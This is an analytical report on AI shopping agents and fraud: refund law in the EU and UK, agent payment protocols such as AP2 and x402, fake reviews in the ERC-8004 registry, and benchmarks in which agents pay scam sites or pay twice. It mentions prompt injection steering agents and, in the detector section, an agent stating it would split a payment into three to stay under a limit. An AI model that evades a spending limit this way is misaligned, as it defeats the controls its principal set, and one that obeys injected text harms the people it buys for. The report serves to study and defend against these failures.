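If P is the amount by which the precaution lowers the probability of loss, this is the check rule without false alarms. A $10 call that catches 90% of cheats prevents an expected loss of $108 on the laptops but only 36 cents on a cable bought with an irreversible payment. By the same test, a $10 call about the first Patco payment was worth making if it had more than a one in 5,700 chance of stopping a theft.

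The formula didn't decide *Patco*, because the court held that Article 4A displaced the negligence claim. Its L also includes losses to other people, which the agent's own calculation leaves out if its principal looks after only its own money.

### Who pays after a fraud

European law distinguishes between payments the customer authorised and those the customer did not. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Payment services* (2026) describes an unauthorised payment. A woman in Poland was selling something online when a supposed buyer sent her a link to a copy of her bank's website. She typed in her login details, and the thief took about €700. Her bank refused to refund her because it considered her grossly negligent.

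On 15 October 2026 the court ruled that the bank had to refund the customer first, by the end of the next business day. The only exception is when the bank reasonably suspects the customer of fraud and reports its grounds to the authorities. The bank can reclaim the money later if it proves the customer was grossly negligent.

Customers who were tricked into making a payment themselves have much less protection. Payment users bore about 85% of fraud losses on transfers in 2024, compared with 38% on cards. The EBA and ECB suspect this is partly because some providers treat every authenticated transfer as authorised. EconoTimes' *Irish Central Bank Calls for Payment Safeguards as Fraud Losses Rise* (2026) reports similar figures for Ireland in 2025, when users bore €84 million of €112.7 million in losses.

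New EU rules would partly change this. Member states' governments approved them by 27 votes to 0 in October, according to Berryman's *Two EU sites, two clocks* (2026). The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026) reports that a parliamentary committee also approved them on 1 December and that the final vote is due on 14 December. Banks would have to refund customers tricked by someone posing as their bank, usually within 15 business days, and the name check would cover every transfer. The refund wouldn't help victims of a fake laptop shop, because the shop doesn't pose as a bank.

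British rules go further and, since October 2024, have required banks to reimburse consumers, very small businesses and small charities for most domestic transfers that a fraudster tricked them into making. The limit was initially £85,000 per claim, and the bank may hold back up to £100. The payer's bank and the recipient's bank split the cost equally. Customers who were grossly negligent can lose the refund, and a dispute with a genuine seller about poor goods doesn't count as fraud.

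Reimbursement weakens the link between the size of a payment and the value of checking it. A very small firm that sends £12,000 to a fake shop might lose only £100, while one that sends £40 might lose all of it. If the probability of fraud is 1%, the firm's expected loss on the larger order falls from £120 to £1, so a call that costs £5 is no longer worth making as protection against fraud. The recipient's bank now stands to lose almost £6,000, so it has a strong reason to find out who opened the account.

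Card payments shift the loss through chargebacks, in which the buyer's bank takes the money back from the seller's bank. The seller's bank then tries to recover it from the seller, and bears the loss if the seller has disappeared. That bank has seen the seller's application and sees all the seller's card sales, so it can usually check the seller more easily than any one buyer can.

The table shows what a check on the laptop seller is worth to the principal. It uses the earlier values and the check that catches 90% of cheats and wrongly flags 5% of honest sellers. The European averages cover all kinds of fraud, so victims of a fake shop may bear a different share of the loss.

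| Payment | Share of the loss the principal bears | Value of perfect information | Value of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversible | 100% | $120 | $48.60 |
| Transfer, European average | 85% | $102 | $32.40 |
| Card, European average | 38% | $45.60 | Nothing |
| Card, with the disputes assumed earlier | 20% | $24 | Nothing |

If the principal bears less than 55% of the loss, this check isn't worth running for the principal at any stake, even if it's free, because it turns away just as many honest sellers while much of the savings goes to others. The check is worth $48.60 to the principal and the banks together, so an agent that considers only its principal's share will check too little. Refund rules with an excess or an exception for gross negligence partly correct this.

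### When an agent made the purchase

Most of these rules assume that a person decides on each payment. As of late 2026, the clearest cases are those where the agent makes little difference. If a thief steals an EU customer's login details and pays with them, the bank has to refund the customer first, as in the Polish case. If a card purchase never arrives, the buyer's right to dispute it shouldn't depend on whether a person or a program placed the order.

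When an agent buys the wrong thing, the customer usually pays. According to Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?*, American Express is the only card provider that protects customers against incorrect purchases by AI. The article relies heavily on the head of one identity-verification company, so it is better evidence of current practice than of what a court would decide. It recommends giving the agent a separate account with a limited balance, which limits the possible loss no matter who is liable.

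It is much less clear who pays when an agent exceeds its principal's spending limit, or when a dishonest website manipulates it into paying. The principal let the agent buy things but did not agree to that payment. The bank can argue that the order came with valid credentials from software the principal, its customer, had chosen. Under section 4A-202, an order also counts as authorised if the law of agency binds the customer to it, but judges developed that law for human employees and brokers.

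Under European authentication rules, a principal can't approve a payment in advance if the agent has yet to find the seller, because the payer has to be aware of the amount and the payee, and the authentication code is valid only for those two. The agent could still make payments of up to €30 until they reach the cumulative limit, or pay sellers on a list of trusted recipients that the principal has approved. For firms, regulators can also accept special corporate payment systems that are equally secure. Otherwise, a €12,000 transfer to a new seller needs the principal's approval, and the agent also has most reason to ask about such a payment.

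A court also has to know whose agent acted. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) call this the problem of "thin" identity. Before the law can hold a person responsible for an AI agent's action, someone has to connect the action to that person. This can be hard when one agent passes work to several others and some of them no longer exist when someone investigates. The paper proposes a new kind of company that humans own and AI agents run, with a digital certificate on every action it takes. An ordinary purchase doesn't need such a company if a signed mandate links the payment to the principal, although the mandate alone doesn't settle who bears the loss.

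## What do the protocols for buying agents check?

A signed mandate can show a shop and a bank that an AI agent has permission to buy. Since 2025, technology and payment companies have published several protocols (shared rules for the messages that programs send each other) based on mandates or similar evidence. Most of these protocols help sellers and banks check the buyer's agent, but they give the agent much less help in deciding whether a seller is honest.

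### How a mandate works

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can yet prevent prompt injection, in which text on a web page or in a message takes control of an agent. The protocol therefore treats every agent, including the buyer's own, as a possible attacker. Ordinary software has to check the signatures and limits, because such text could cause a language model to skip those checks.

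If the principal is available, they look at the finished order and approve it themselves. The procedure is longer when the agent buys on its own. Suppose a manager wants it to order laptops over the weekend:

1. The agent drafts the conditions, such as the acceptable models, the quantity, the permitted sellers and the highest price. The manager reads them on a screen that no language model controls and approves them, perhaps with a fingerprint.
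2. This produces two "open" mandates, one for the goods and one for the payment. Both contain the agent's public key, so no other program can use them, and they should expire as soon as the task allows.
3. The agent fills a cart, and the seller signs a record of the order.
4. The agent signs two "closed" mandates for that order. Each contains a hash, a short code computed from the seller's record, so a thief can't attach the mandates to a different order.
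5. The manager's digital wallet, or whoever else holds the payment details, checks the payment mandate and releases a payment token. The seller checks the mandate for the goods, and its payment processor checks the one for the payment. Both return signed receipts.

The conditions can limit each payment, the total budget, the number of payments and the dates. If the seller or the wallet can't determine whether an order meets these conditions, either can request the manager's direct approval.

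The budget limits how much a seller can collect by splitting a large charge into smaller payments. Without a budget, a mandate that allows payments of up to $200 at any time would let a seller collect $12,000 in sixty payments. With a budget of $1,000, the wallet would refuse the sixth $200 payment. These limits are easy to get wrong because the documentation defines the maximum payment in cents but gives 100.50 as an example, and its example of a budget is 1000.00. A developer who confused the units could turn a $200 limit into a $20,000 one.

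A spending limit also doesn't protect the money it allows the agent to spend. A $46 maximum in the mandate for the cable stops a dishonest shop from charging $400, but a mandate for $12,000 worth of laptops lets a fake shop take the whole $12,000. AP2's designers accept this risk. They expect attackers to sometimes steer an agent towards a bad product, and rely on the mandate to cap the loss.

### What the agent learns about the seller

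AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* sets out what the seller, the wallet, the card network and the payment processor must verify. It has no equivalent rules for an agent choosing a seller. The shopping agent's duties listed in the documentation include obtaining mandates, protecting the buyer's privacy and avoiding double payments, but not vetting sellers.

The agent gets the seller's signature on the order. AP2's guide for developers says the seller can't later deny its offer, including the items and the full price with tax and shipping. This helps if a real shop tries to charge more than it quoted, but a fake shop can sign an order just as easily.

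The list of permitted sellers is more useful against fraud. A firm can vet twenty suppliers once, put them on the list and let its agent buy from any of them. But the agent can't use the list to judge a shop it has just found. Each entry needs only an identifier and a name, with the website optional, so the list is only as reliable as the system that assigns the identifiers.

If the laptops never arrive, the mandates and receipts show what the principal approved and what the seller promised. They don't show whether the seller shipped them, and AP2 leaves the rules for disputes to others. The records make it easier for the principal to prove what the seller offered, but harder to claim that nobody authorised the purchase.

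This imbalance makes sense for card payments, because the seller's bank already vets the seller and may have to cover a chargeback. Only a way to check the buyer's agent was missing. AP2's first version concentrated on cards, but its developers plan to add instant bank transfers and digital currencies, and they already publish a sample that pays through x402. With those payment methods, there may be no bank that has checked the seller and will return the money.

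### Six designs compared

The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which Google published in January 2026, covers the whole checkout. *Under the Hood* (Handa and Gupta, 2026) describes it as a common language for shopping apps, businesses and payment providers. By default, a person has to complete the purchase. An agent can complete it alone only if both sides support the AP2 extension, under which the business signs the terms of the order. The shopping app's signature must then cover the business's signature, so neither side can change the terms afterwards undetected.

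OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) gives the seller a payment token that works only for that seller, up to a maximum amount and for a limited time. A dishonest seller could keep the money for an order it never ships, but it couldn't use the token for a larger charge or sell it to someone else. (Virtuals Protocol, a blockchain platform, has an unrelated Agent Commerce Protocol with the same initials.)

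Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol helps shops tell approved shopping agents from malicious bots. The agent signs its web requests, and the shop checks the signature against a published key. Mastercard Agent Pay registers agents and gives them tokens that stand in for the card number. Mastercard and Google have developed Verifiable Intent, which lets users authorise and control an agent's actions, according to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body best known for login standards. In April, the FIDO Alliance (2026) announced it would use AP2 and Verifiable Intent as starting points for common specifications.

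Other work in the card industry has the same focus. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that EMVCo, which maintains technical standards for cards, is developing a way for sellers, banks and networks to see what a consumer authorised an agent to do. They don't routinely exchange this information today.

x402 asks for the least. The buyer's signature proves control of a wallet, and neither side has to reveal who it is.

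| Protocol | Who checks whom | What the parties sign | Effect of the amount | Can the buyer reverse the payment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP2 | Seller, wallet, network and processor check the agent's permission | Order, mandates and receipts | Must be within the principal's limits | Depends on the payment method |
| ACP (OpenAI and Stripe) | Payment provider checks that the charge fits the token | Messages between the agent's platform and the seller | Must be within the token's limit | Depends on the payment method |
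| UCP | Seller checks the buyer's approval | Order and mandates, with the AP2 extension | As in AP2, with the extension | Depends on the payment method |
| Visa Trusted Agent Protocol | Seller checks the agent | The agent's web requests | None | Yes, through a card dispute |
| Mastercard Agent Pay | Mastercard and banks check the agent and its permission | A record of what the user authorised, with Verifiable Intent | Must be within the user's limits | Yes, through a card dispute |
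| x402 | Seller or an intermediary checks the payment | The payment | None | No, unless the seller sends a refund |

Most of these designs can block a payment that exceeds a limit, but they don't check the seller more closely when the price is higher. Banks and card networks can still run their own fraud checks on large payments. The agent, or the firm that configures it, has to add any rule that a $12,000 order needs more vetting than a $40 one.

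The newer Machine Payments Protocol, from Stripe and the payments blockchain Tempo, does more to protect a buyer of data. Like x402, it uses the web's standard "payment required" code, but Mao and colleagues describe how it adds sessions, in which the buyer puts money in escrow and signs small vouchers as it uses the service. An agent that wants 50,000 price quotes doesn't have to pay $350 in advance and can stop signing when it finds bad quotes, though it still has to test them.

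More protocols keep appearing. *Sierra announces Personal Agent Protocol, an open standard for personal AI agents* (Dina, 2026) reports that Sierra, Meta, Shopify, Stripe and Walmart launched another in October, although Stripe and Shopify already supported a rival run by Visa. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) advises sellers not to wait for a single winner because there probably won't be one. Many honest shops will therefore support a different protocol or none, so an agent shouldn't treat a missing signature as a sign of fraud.

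### Whose agent is it?

If the counterparty is itself an AI agent, the buyer needs to know who runs it. The payments industry calls checks on an agent's identity, operator and authority "Know Your Agent", a name adapted from the know-your-customer checks that banks make.

Such checks are less useful if every company has its own version. In *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable*, McConvey (2026) reported in September that the three companies wanted to simplify agent payments for service providers, agent platforms and marketplaces while keeping strong safeguards. Buyers could also benefit if the resulting checks covered sellers' agents. For example, when a supplier's agent offers 30% off, the buyer's agent could confirm that the supplier runs that agent and has authorised the discount.

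Knowing who operates an agent also makes it harder for a cheater to return under a new name, unless the check establishes only that some registered company operates the agent.

### Trust that depends on the stake

Several proposals vary the amount of checking with what is at risk. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev et al.) distinguishes reputation, which is public, from trust, which is a private threshold that depends on the task. A record good enough for a small job may not be good enough for a large one. Under this framework, less trusted agents would face mandatory oversight and caps on transaction value, while those with a strong reputation could work with minimal intervention.

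Permissions would follow the same pattern. For routine tasks that are easy to undo, an agent could have standing permission. For high-stakes tasks, it would get access only when needed and only for that task, sometimes after a human approves. If its reputation suddenly dropped, software would cancel its permissions immediately. Under the framework, an agent may skip negotiation and verification for short, low-risk tasks with a predictable outcome, because these steps can cost more than the task is worth. A single $0.007 data request would usually qualify for this exemption.

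Tomašev and colleagues propose a framework but don't test it, and they give no formula for the caps. Their framework could use the cap on exposure from the inspection formula. That cap is zero for a seller with nothing to lose, so a new shop would have to offer a deposit or escrow before it could sell anything on trust.

The framework also relies heavily on reputation. Tomašev and colleagues mention that an agent could build a good record by accepting only easy tasks, much as dishonest sellers build one through small sales. They suggest replacing the single reputation score with signed credentials for particular skills.

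Hu and Rong (2025), in *Inter-Agent Trust Models*, compare six kinds of evidence and protection that agents can use. For a purchase, they would look roughly like this:

| Trust model | Example in a purchase |
|---|---|
| Claim | The shop describes itself on its own website |
| Brief | A third party signs a credential about the shop |
| Reputation | Earlier customers rate the shop |
| Proof | Cryptography shows that a program ran correctly |
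| Stake | The shop puts down a deposit that it loses if it cheats |
| Constraint | A mandate limits what the agent can spend |

Hu and Rong conclude that no single trust model is enough. Claims and ratings are especially weak when a language model reads them, because false statements or hidden instructions can mislead it. They would therefore require proof or a stake before high-impact actions, and use credentials and reputation to find and compare counterparties. This agrees with the earlier result that a deposit can replace a lot of investigation. Proof is less helpful for physical goods, since no calculation can show that a box contains twenty laptops.

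ERC-8004, a proposed standard for Ethereum and compatible networks, is designed to build such tiers into shared public records. One registry gives each agent an identity, a second collects feedback from clients, and a third stores independent checks of agents' work. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that client feedback is meant for low-stakes tasks. For high-stakes tasks, a validator could put up a deposit and repeat the work, or it could supply a cryptographic proof or evidence from secure hardware that a program ran correctly.

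This fits the check rule, but the strongest tier is designed to check computation. A buyer could use it to confirm that a data seller calculated an average correctly, but not that the underlying prices were current or that a courier delivered a parcel.

Escrow would suit goods better, but many agents have traded without it. According to Mao and colleagues, the developers of the escrow standard ERC-8183 counted more than $3 million in transactions that agents on the Virtuals platform had made with each other without escrow or verification. Nobody has audited that figure. The cryptocurrency company OKX lists escrow in its agent payment protocol, but Mao and colleagues found that the company's documents describe the feature inconsistently.

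### What ERC-8004's registries contain

Xiong and colleagues collected all ERC-8004 registrations and feedback on three blockchains from the standard's launch in late January 2026 until 13 May. They found 173,473 registered agents and about 155,000 feedback records.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
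| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated fakes | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left after removing theirs | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of moving a score past 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Most of the registrations are placeholders. On Ethereum, 53% have no link to a description file, and fewer than 3% of the registration transactions created almost half of the agents in bulk. The 3% to 15% may overstate how many agents work, because the count in the paper's main text requires only that the file list a service address, although the abstract describes these addresses as live.

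The feedback is harder to use than ordinary star ratings because reviewers can enter almost any number under any label. Some enter a score out of 100, some a score out of 5, and others a response time or revenue in dollars. Even records labeled "review" use different scales. Agents' scores on one blockchain also don't correlate significantly with their scores on another, which is some evidence that the scores don't measure honesty or skill.

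One extreme value can change an average completely. The most-rated agent had 1,552 records with an average of 99.9, and a single score of about −155,000 would bring that down to zero. Capping scores at 100 would help, but not much. If an agent has n ratings with an average of m, the number of extra 100-point ratings needed to raise the average to 90 is

n(90 − m)/(100 − 90), rounded up.

A seller with ten ratings that average 80 would need ten more, which would cost less than three cents at the median cost on Base. Half of the agents with comparable ratings needed only one.

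ERC-8004 forbids owners to rate their own agents, but an owner can send money to a new wallet and rate the agent from there. Xiong and colleagues looked for such reviewers by tracing which wallet first funded each one and flagging groups with a common source. This method can wrongly flag honest reviewers, since a platform may fund wallets for many users. In the largest groups, however, reviewers also gave the same scores and labels to one agent after another, which looks much more like automation than independent opinion.

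Some of the suspicious feedback was negative. Among agents with both flagged and unflagged reviews, the flagged reviews raised scores by a median of 11 points on Ethereum but lowered them by a median of 9 on BNB Smart Chain. Xiong and colleagues did not measure whether any buyer lost money because of a manipulated score.

Suppose the purchasing agent accepted only sellers on Base with an average score above 90 from at least 100 reviews. A cheat could pass by writing all 100 reviews for about 27 cents, a trivial expense for a $12,000 fraud. A competitor could get an honest seller rejected by adding one record that pushes its average below 90.

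The standard's designers tell buyers to choose which reviewers to count rather than use the raw average, and they expect other services to rate the reviewers. Xiong and colleagues found that these reviewer ratings don't exist yet, although at least one service, Helixa, ignores the raw average and calculates its own score. A purchasing agent could also count only reviews from firms its principal knows, but usually there won't be any.

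Xiong and colleagues recommend that the registry require evidence of a real transaction with each review. At least 98.7% of the records on each blockchain had neither proof of payment nor a link to a task, and about 94% of reviewers on Base had never sent the type of transfer that x402 payments in USDC use. If a seller could pay itself through a second wallet, requiring a payment would add little to the cost of fake reviews. Ling and colleagues found that many x402 payments already followed this circular pattern.

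Another recommendation, which would do more to solve the problem, is to make influencing a score cost more as the value of the business that depends on it rises. For example, reviewers could pay a deposit that they lose if a dispute shows their review was false. However, somebody would have to judge those disputes, and honest customers might not leave reviews if they had to risk money.

The registry for independent checks had no confirmed deployment on the main networks by 13 May. An agent following ERC-8004's tiers for a $12,000 order would therefore have found only the feedback meant for small tasks and had to arrange its own escrow, deposit or phone call.

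## Which losses do identity checks miss?

A data seller can have the right web domain and payment address, deliver real data, and still charge 30% more than its own list price. Srivastava and Paul (2026) use this example in *Agentic Commerce Bench* to show that an identity check can work correctly and still miss the loss, because the seller is who it claims to be.

To catch such a seller, the agent needs evidence about the transaction itself. It has to compare the price with a list price or another seller's offer, the bill with its past receipts, and the delivery with the order.

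### Price, bill and delivery

An agent often pays a different price from the first one it sees. *CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in simulated marketplaces that contain no impostors but favour certain products. In one experiment, the search results showed only the price of a product's basic version, while the product page showed the price of the version the user had asked for. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, at a low reasoning setting, made the wrong purchase in 35 of 60 trials, each time choosing the product with the misleading price.

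Disclosure rules only partly prevent unexpected charges. Since May 2025, US sellers of short-term lodging and live-event tickets have had to show a total price. But *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) points out that this total can leave out shipping and government charges until just before the buyer agrees to pay. An agent with a fixed budget should therefore wait for the final total before agreeing to pay, and stop if it can't find one.

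Bills are harder to check when only the seller can measure what it supplied. AI companies charge for model access by the token, and *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example in which a provider could bill a four-token answer as seven tokens without changing the text the customer sees. *What the Middleman Delivers* (2026) found that five relays, companies that resell access to other companies' models, reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service did for identical requests. The cause is unknown and may not be fraud, but a buyer who used only the relay would have had no official count for comparison. *Token Inflation* (2026) demonstrates how a provider can inflate its counts without being caught by specialised audits.

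Deliveries are easier to check, but agents don't always check them. In *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026), 18 models ran online shops for a simulated year and bought stock from 576 suppliers, 152 of them dishonest. Some of the dishonest suppliers charged ordinary prices but shipped only 60% to 70% of the order. GPT-5.5 ordered 150 packs of ibuprofen from one of them and received a notice that 103 had arrived. It never compared the two numbers, and the missing packs cost it about ¥5,260.

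Other suppliers sent defective goods, which take longer to discover, so a clean record is weak evidence until customers have had time to complain. Before GPT-5.5 reordered smartphones from one such supplier, it looked up returns on the previous batch and found none. But it had sold only four of the twelve phones, and customers took three to seven days to return a faulty one. Ten days later, customers were returning half the phones it had sold from that batch.

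The models spent between 0.12% and 20.11% of their purchasing money with dishonest suppliers, and the share varied widely between runs of the same model. GPT-5.6 Sol spent 18% with dishonest suppliers and still earned more than any other model, partly because they often delivered most of what they sold. A buyer loses a third of the stake when a supplier ships two thirds of an order, but all of it to a fake shop. The check rule therefore justifies less checking for short deliveries, though comparing the amount received with the amount ordered takes almost no effort.

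### What automatic detectors catch

Srivastava and Paul generated artificial traffic from statistics on 1,647 service operations and 1,068 payments in a real payment system for agents. They added twenty kinds of fraud, six of which involve a genuine seller. Their detectors examine prices, payment details and each agent's spending history. They adjusted the detectors using honest traffic alone, aiming to send no more than 10% of honest sessions to review. In the test, the detectors flagged 6.5% of honest sessions.

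For eight of the twenty kinds of fraud, the detectors flagged fraudulent sessions no more often than honest ones. Four of those eight involve genuine sellers.

| What the genuine seller does | What could expose it | Share of sessions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Charges more than its list price | The list price | 3% |
| Charges this buyer more than others | Other buyers' prices | 6% |
| Adds a fee for nothing | The agreed price | 0% |
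| Reveals part of the price late | The final total | 43% |
| Provokes a second payment | Past receipts | 100% |
| Delivers a cheaper version | A test of what arrived | 4% |

Each percentage rests on only 25 to 40 sessions, so small differences between them mean little.

Overcharging is hard to detect because honest sellers also sometimes charge more than they quoted. In the honest traffic, 14.6% of purchases cost over 15% more than the quote, and 4.8% cost over 45% more. The dishonest sellers added between 15% and 70%. Srivastava and Paul made these ranges overlap on purpose, since otherwise a simple cutoff would catch every overcharge. They estimate that catching more overcharges would mean refusing about a fifth of honest traffic.

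The overlap probably explains only some of the missed overcharges. The detectors allowed prices up to 45% above the quote. If the overcharges were spread evenly between 15% and 70%, almost half would have exceeded that limit, yet the detectors flagged only one session in 36. A price alert alone may not have raised the combined risk score enough to trigger a review. Whatever the reason, a system that flags 3% of overcharging sellers and 6.5% of honest ones gives a buyer no useful evidence of overcharging.

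Srivastava and Paul expect checkout protocols such as UCP to help, because these protocols tie the quote to a particular order and let the buyer compare the amount it authorised with the amount the seller collects. They had no agent traffic from such a system to test this.

Repeat payments are much easier to catch, because the agent either has a receipt or doesn't. The detectors flagged every session in which a seller provoked a second payment, and 410 of the 411 in which an agent paid twice by accident. In the simulated traffic, about 20% of payments fail, agents retry 70% of those, and 65% of the retries pay again, so agents pay twice for roughly 9% of purchases. An agent can avoid paying twice by giving a retry the same reference code as the original payment, so that the payment system recognises it as a repeat.

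Security tools for agents mostly look for other problems. Srivastava and Paul tested garak, which scans for jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions). It detected a jailbreak, but gave a score of zero to an agent's statement that it would split a payment into three to stay under a limit.

Adding detectors can also create too many false alarms. Suppose seven detectors each wrongly flag 10% of honest sessions. If their mistakes are independent, at least one will flag 1 − 0.9⁷, or 52%, of honest sessions. Srivastava and Paul put the figure at 47%, presumably because some detectors flag the same sessions. To avoid sending half the honest traffic to review, they combine the results into one score and apply the 10% limit to that. Raising the limit to 20% increased the share of fraud caught from 44% to 69% but allowed twice as many false alarms.

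The results may not carry over to other markets, because only six agents made payments in the system that supplied the statistics, and one of them made 81.6% of the payments. Srivastava and Paul also work for Gordon AI, which sells into this market. The page for one of its fraud detectors, *acb-guard-session-graph-rf*, describes the company's own payment system for agents. Gordon benefits if buyers worry about fraud, although its detectors did poorly in the benchmark.

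### Reviews that cost more than the payment

The median payment in Gordon's system is $0.007, and 99% of payments are $0.25 or less. A human review, which Srivastava and Paul assume costs $1, would cost 143 times the median payment. They calculate that running their detectors on the test traffic would cost about $130 to protect $18 of payments, though another passage gives $138. Even at ten cents a review, the cost would be 1.3 times the value of the payments.

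The true cost would probably be higher. The reported figures imply about 118 reviews, which matches the number of honest sessions the detectors flagged. Reviewing the flagged sessions with real losses would cost extra.

| Median payment | Cost of detection, reviews and missed losses, as a multiple of the payments protected |
|---|---|
| $0.007 | 7.2 |
| $0.05 | 1.2 |
| $0.50 | 0.30 |
| $5 | 0.22 |
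| $500 | 0.21 |

Srivastava and Paul place break-even near a median payment of $0.05. At that point, the total cost is about equal to the sum of all the payments, which no principal would accept. With the earlier illustrative values, even a perfect review is worth at most an eleventh of the payment, so a $1 review of a single payment isn't worthwhile below $11.

Buyers usually can't make payments this small by card either. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) cites a standard US rate for online card payments of 2.9% plus $0.30, and the $0.30 alone is about 43 times the price of the data request. The buyer therefore also can't seek a chargeback.

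People can still review an accumulated record. Srivastava and Paul suggest that a person examine an agent once there is enough evidence about it to justify the cost, and a firm can review its sellers in the same way. If a data seller adds 30% to a price of $0.007, the firm loses about a fifth of a cent per request, or $105 over 50,000 requests. If the agent thinks there is an even chance that the seller is overcharging, a $1 review that would settle the question is worth its cost when the firm plans at least about 950 more requests.

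A longer record also makes overcharging easier to recognise. Suppose one seller in a hundred adds more than 15% every time, while honest sellers do so on 14.6% of purchases. One high charge raises the probability that the seller is overcharging from 1% to about 6%, and three in a row raise it to 76%. This assumes that honest increases are independent, but an honest seller whose costs have risen will probably keep charging more.

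Srivastava and Paul note that a patient seller can gradually shift what an agent regards as a normal price. The agent therefore also needs a price from outside its own dealings with the seller, such as the advertised price, which the seller can't change for one buyer alone.

### Models that pay twice

*Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026) tested whether models make these comparisons when they can choose their own checks. Twelve models were given the same 80 payment tasks, buying financial data from simulated sellers on a small budget. They paid with real USDC transfers through x402, although all the sellers shared one wallet.

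In 26 of the tasks, the main difficulty was a dishonest seller. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol completed all 26, while GPT-6 Luna completed two. A model's skill at staying within a budget was a poor guide to its performance on these tasks. Claude Sonnet 5.5 completed all 27 tasks that focused on budgets, but only seven of the 26 with dishonest sellers.

When a seller asked an agent to pay again for data it had already bought, the agent paid in 52 of 108 cases. Agents also accepted 60 of 343 quotes above the list price. These two tricks account for 112 (79%) of the 141 scams that Chen and colleagues recorded.

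Ordinary software could check for both before each payment by looking for an earlier receipt for the same item and comparing the quote with the list price. These checks would cost almost nothing because neither needs a language model. Chen and colleagues recommend both but did not test agents with them built in, so 79% is the most these checks could have prevented. The other scams included wrong deliveries, which an agent can catch only by inspecting what it receives.

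The receipt check should work in most markets, as it did in Srivastava and Paul's test, but the price check is less certain to. Chen and colleagues count any payment above the list price as an error, so an agent in their benchmark can refuse higher quotes without turning away an honest seller. Where honest sellers often raise their prices, an agent would do better to ask another seller than to refuse a high quote outright.

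Refusing a scam can cost more than paying it. In one task, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had each spent $0.012 of a $0.024 budget when a seller asked them to pay again for a company filing. Sonnet paid another $0.001 and failed the task. Opus refused, bought the filing elsewhere for $0.010 and passed, which cost its principal $0.009 more than Sonnet's payment. Refusing still makes sense if paying would invite more false charges. Across all the tasks, Sonnet paid all nine repeat charges it received and Opus paid none.

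Opus also cost an average of $0.76 per payment task, including the cost of running the model. That is more than 30 times the data budget in this example, which is another reason to have simple software check the receipt.

Each model attempted each task only once. Chen and colleagues work for BlockRun, which runs the gateway the agents used to access the models, so they too have a commercial interest in agent payments.

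Neither benchmark tests whether agents check more when more money is at risk. Chen and colleagues used only small budgets. Srivastava and Paul estimated the costs for larger payments by changing the median in their calculation, not by observing agents handle them. A model that carelessly pays a tenth of a cent twice might still be careful with a $12,000 laptop order.

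## Do current agents check more when more is at stake?

Many models become more cautious when a mistake would cost more, but they respond by asking permission or refusing, and there is very little sign that they investigate. Nobody appears to have published a direct test, which would give an agent the same unfamiliar seller twice, once for a $40 cable and once for $12,000 worth of laptops, and count the searches, calls and questions before it paid. Researchers have instead measured whether agents pay fake shops, whether they ask permission before acting, and how they choose between bets of different sizes.

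### Agents on rebuilt scam sites

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 363 reported scam websites for *ScamWorld* so that agents could use them without losing real money. Scam sites disappear quickly, so the team collected 88,009 reported addresses and recovered 9,152 complete pages, almost half of them from a web archive. They then chose representative sites and added the missing checkout steps. The sites cover 16 kinds of scam in 26 languages. Another 53 legitimate sites, built the same way, show whether an agent avoids scams only by refusing everything.

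In each task, the agent starts on the site with an ordinary request, such as buying an online course. Many scams become obvious only when the goods never arrive, so every scam site in the test shows at least one warning sign before the agent can pay. A rental site, for example, asks for a $150 deposit to be sent to a private person and states that it won't count towards the rent. About half of the original sites already had such a sign, at least in part, and Wu and colleagues added one to the rest. The test is easier than real shopping in this respect, because a well-made fake laptop shop might show no warning sign.

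Wu and colleagues count an agent as deceived if it takes the final step, such as paying or entering a password, even when it voices doubts.

| Model | Deceived | Stopped and warned the user | Completed the task on legitimate sites | Identified scam sites when asked | Called legitimate sites scams when asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 11% | 79% | 94% | 96% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 18% | 79% | 100% | 88% | 0% |
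| Qwen3.8 Flash | 18% | 81% | 100% | 100% | 9% |
| Kimi K3 | 23% | 76% | 100% | 99% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 26% | 72% | 96% | 99% | 2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 35% | 65% | 100% | 98% | 6% |

Shops that take the money and send nothing are the closest match to the fake laptop seller. On those sites, the deception rate ranged from 16% for GPT-5.6 Luna to 49% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

Most of the six models are their makers' smaller, cheaper ones, although the paper calls them all "frontier" models. Larger models may do much better. In Agent Money Benchmark, GPT-6 Astra did much better than GPT-6 Luna.

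The agents were far more careful with sensitive information than with money. They went ahead in 28% of the scams that asked for a payment, but in only 2% of those that asked for login credentials, card details or access to a digital wallet. Even after raising a concern, they paid in 328 of 1,433 episodes but gave away sensitive details in only 3 of 360. One likely reason is that a request to buy something implies a payment, whereas hardly any shopping task requires a wallet's recovery phrase.

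This is a poor guide to the size of the loss, because a bank transfer to a fake shop is often harder to recover than a payment made with stolen card details.

### Noticing the problem and paying anyway

Agents mentioned a specific risk before the final step in 220 of the 492 episodes in which a site deceived them. One agent noted that a site required 200 rubles to release a 100-ruble bonus, then paid. Five of the six models confirmed a $200 deposit on an investment site that promised a return of 8,000% after 450 days.

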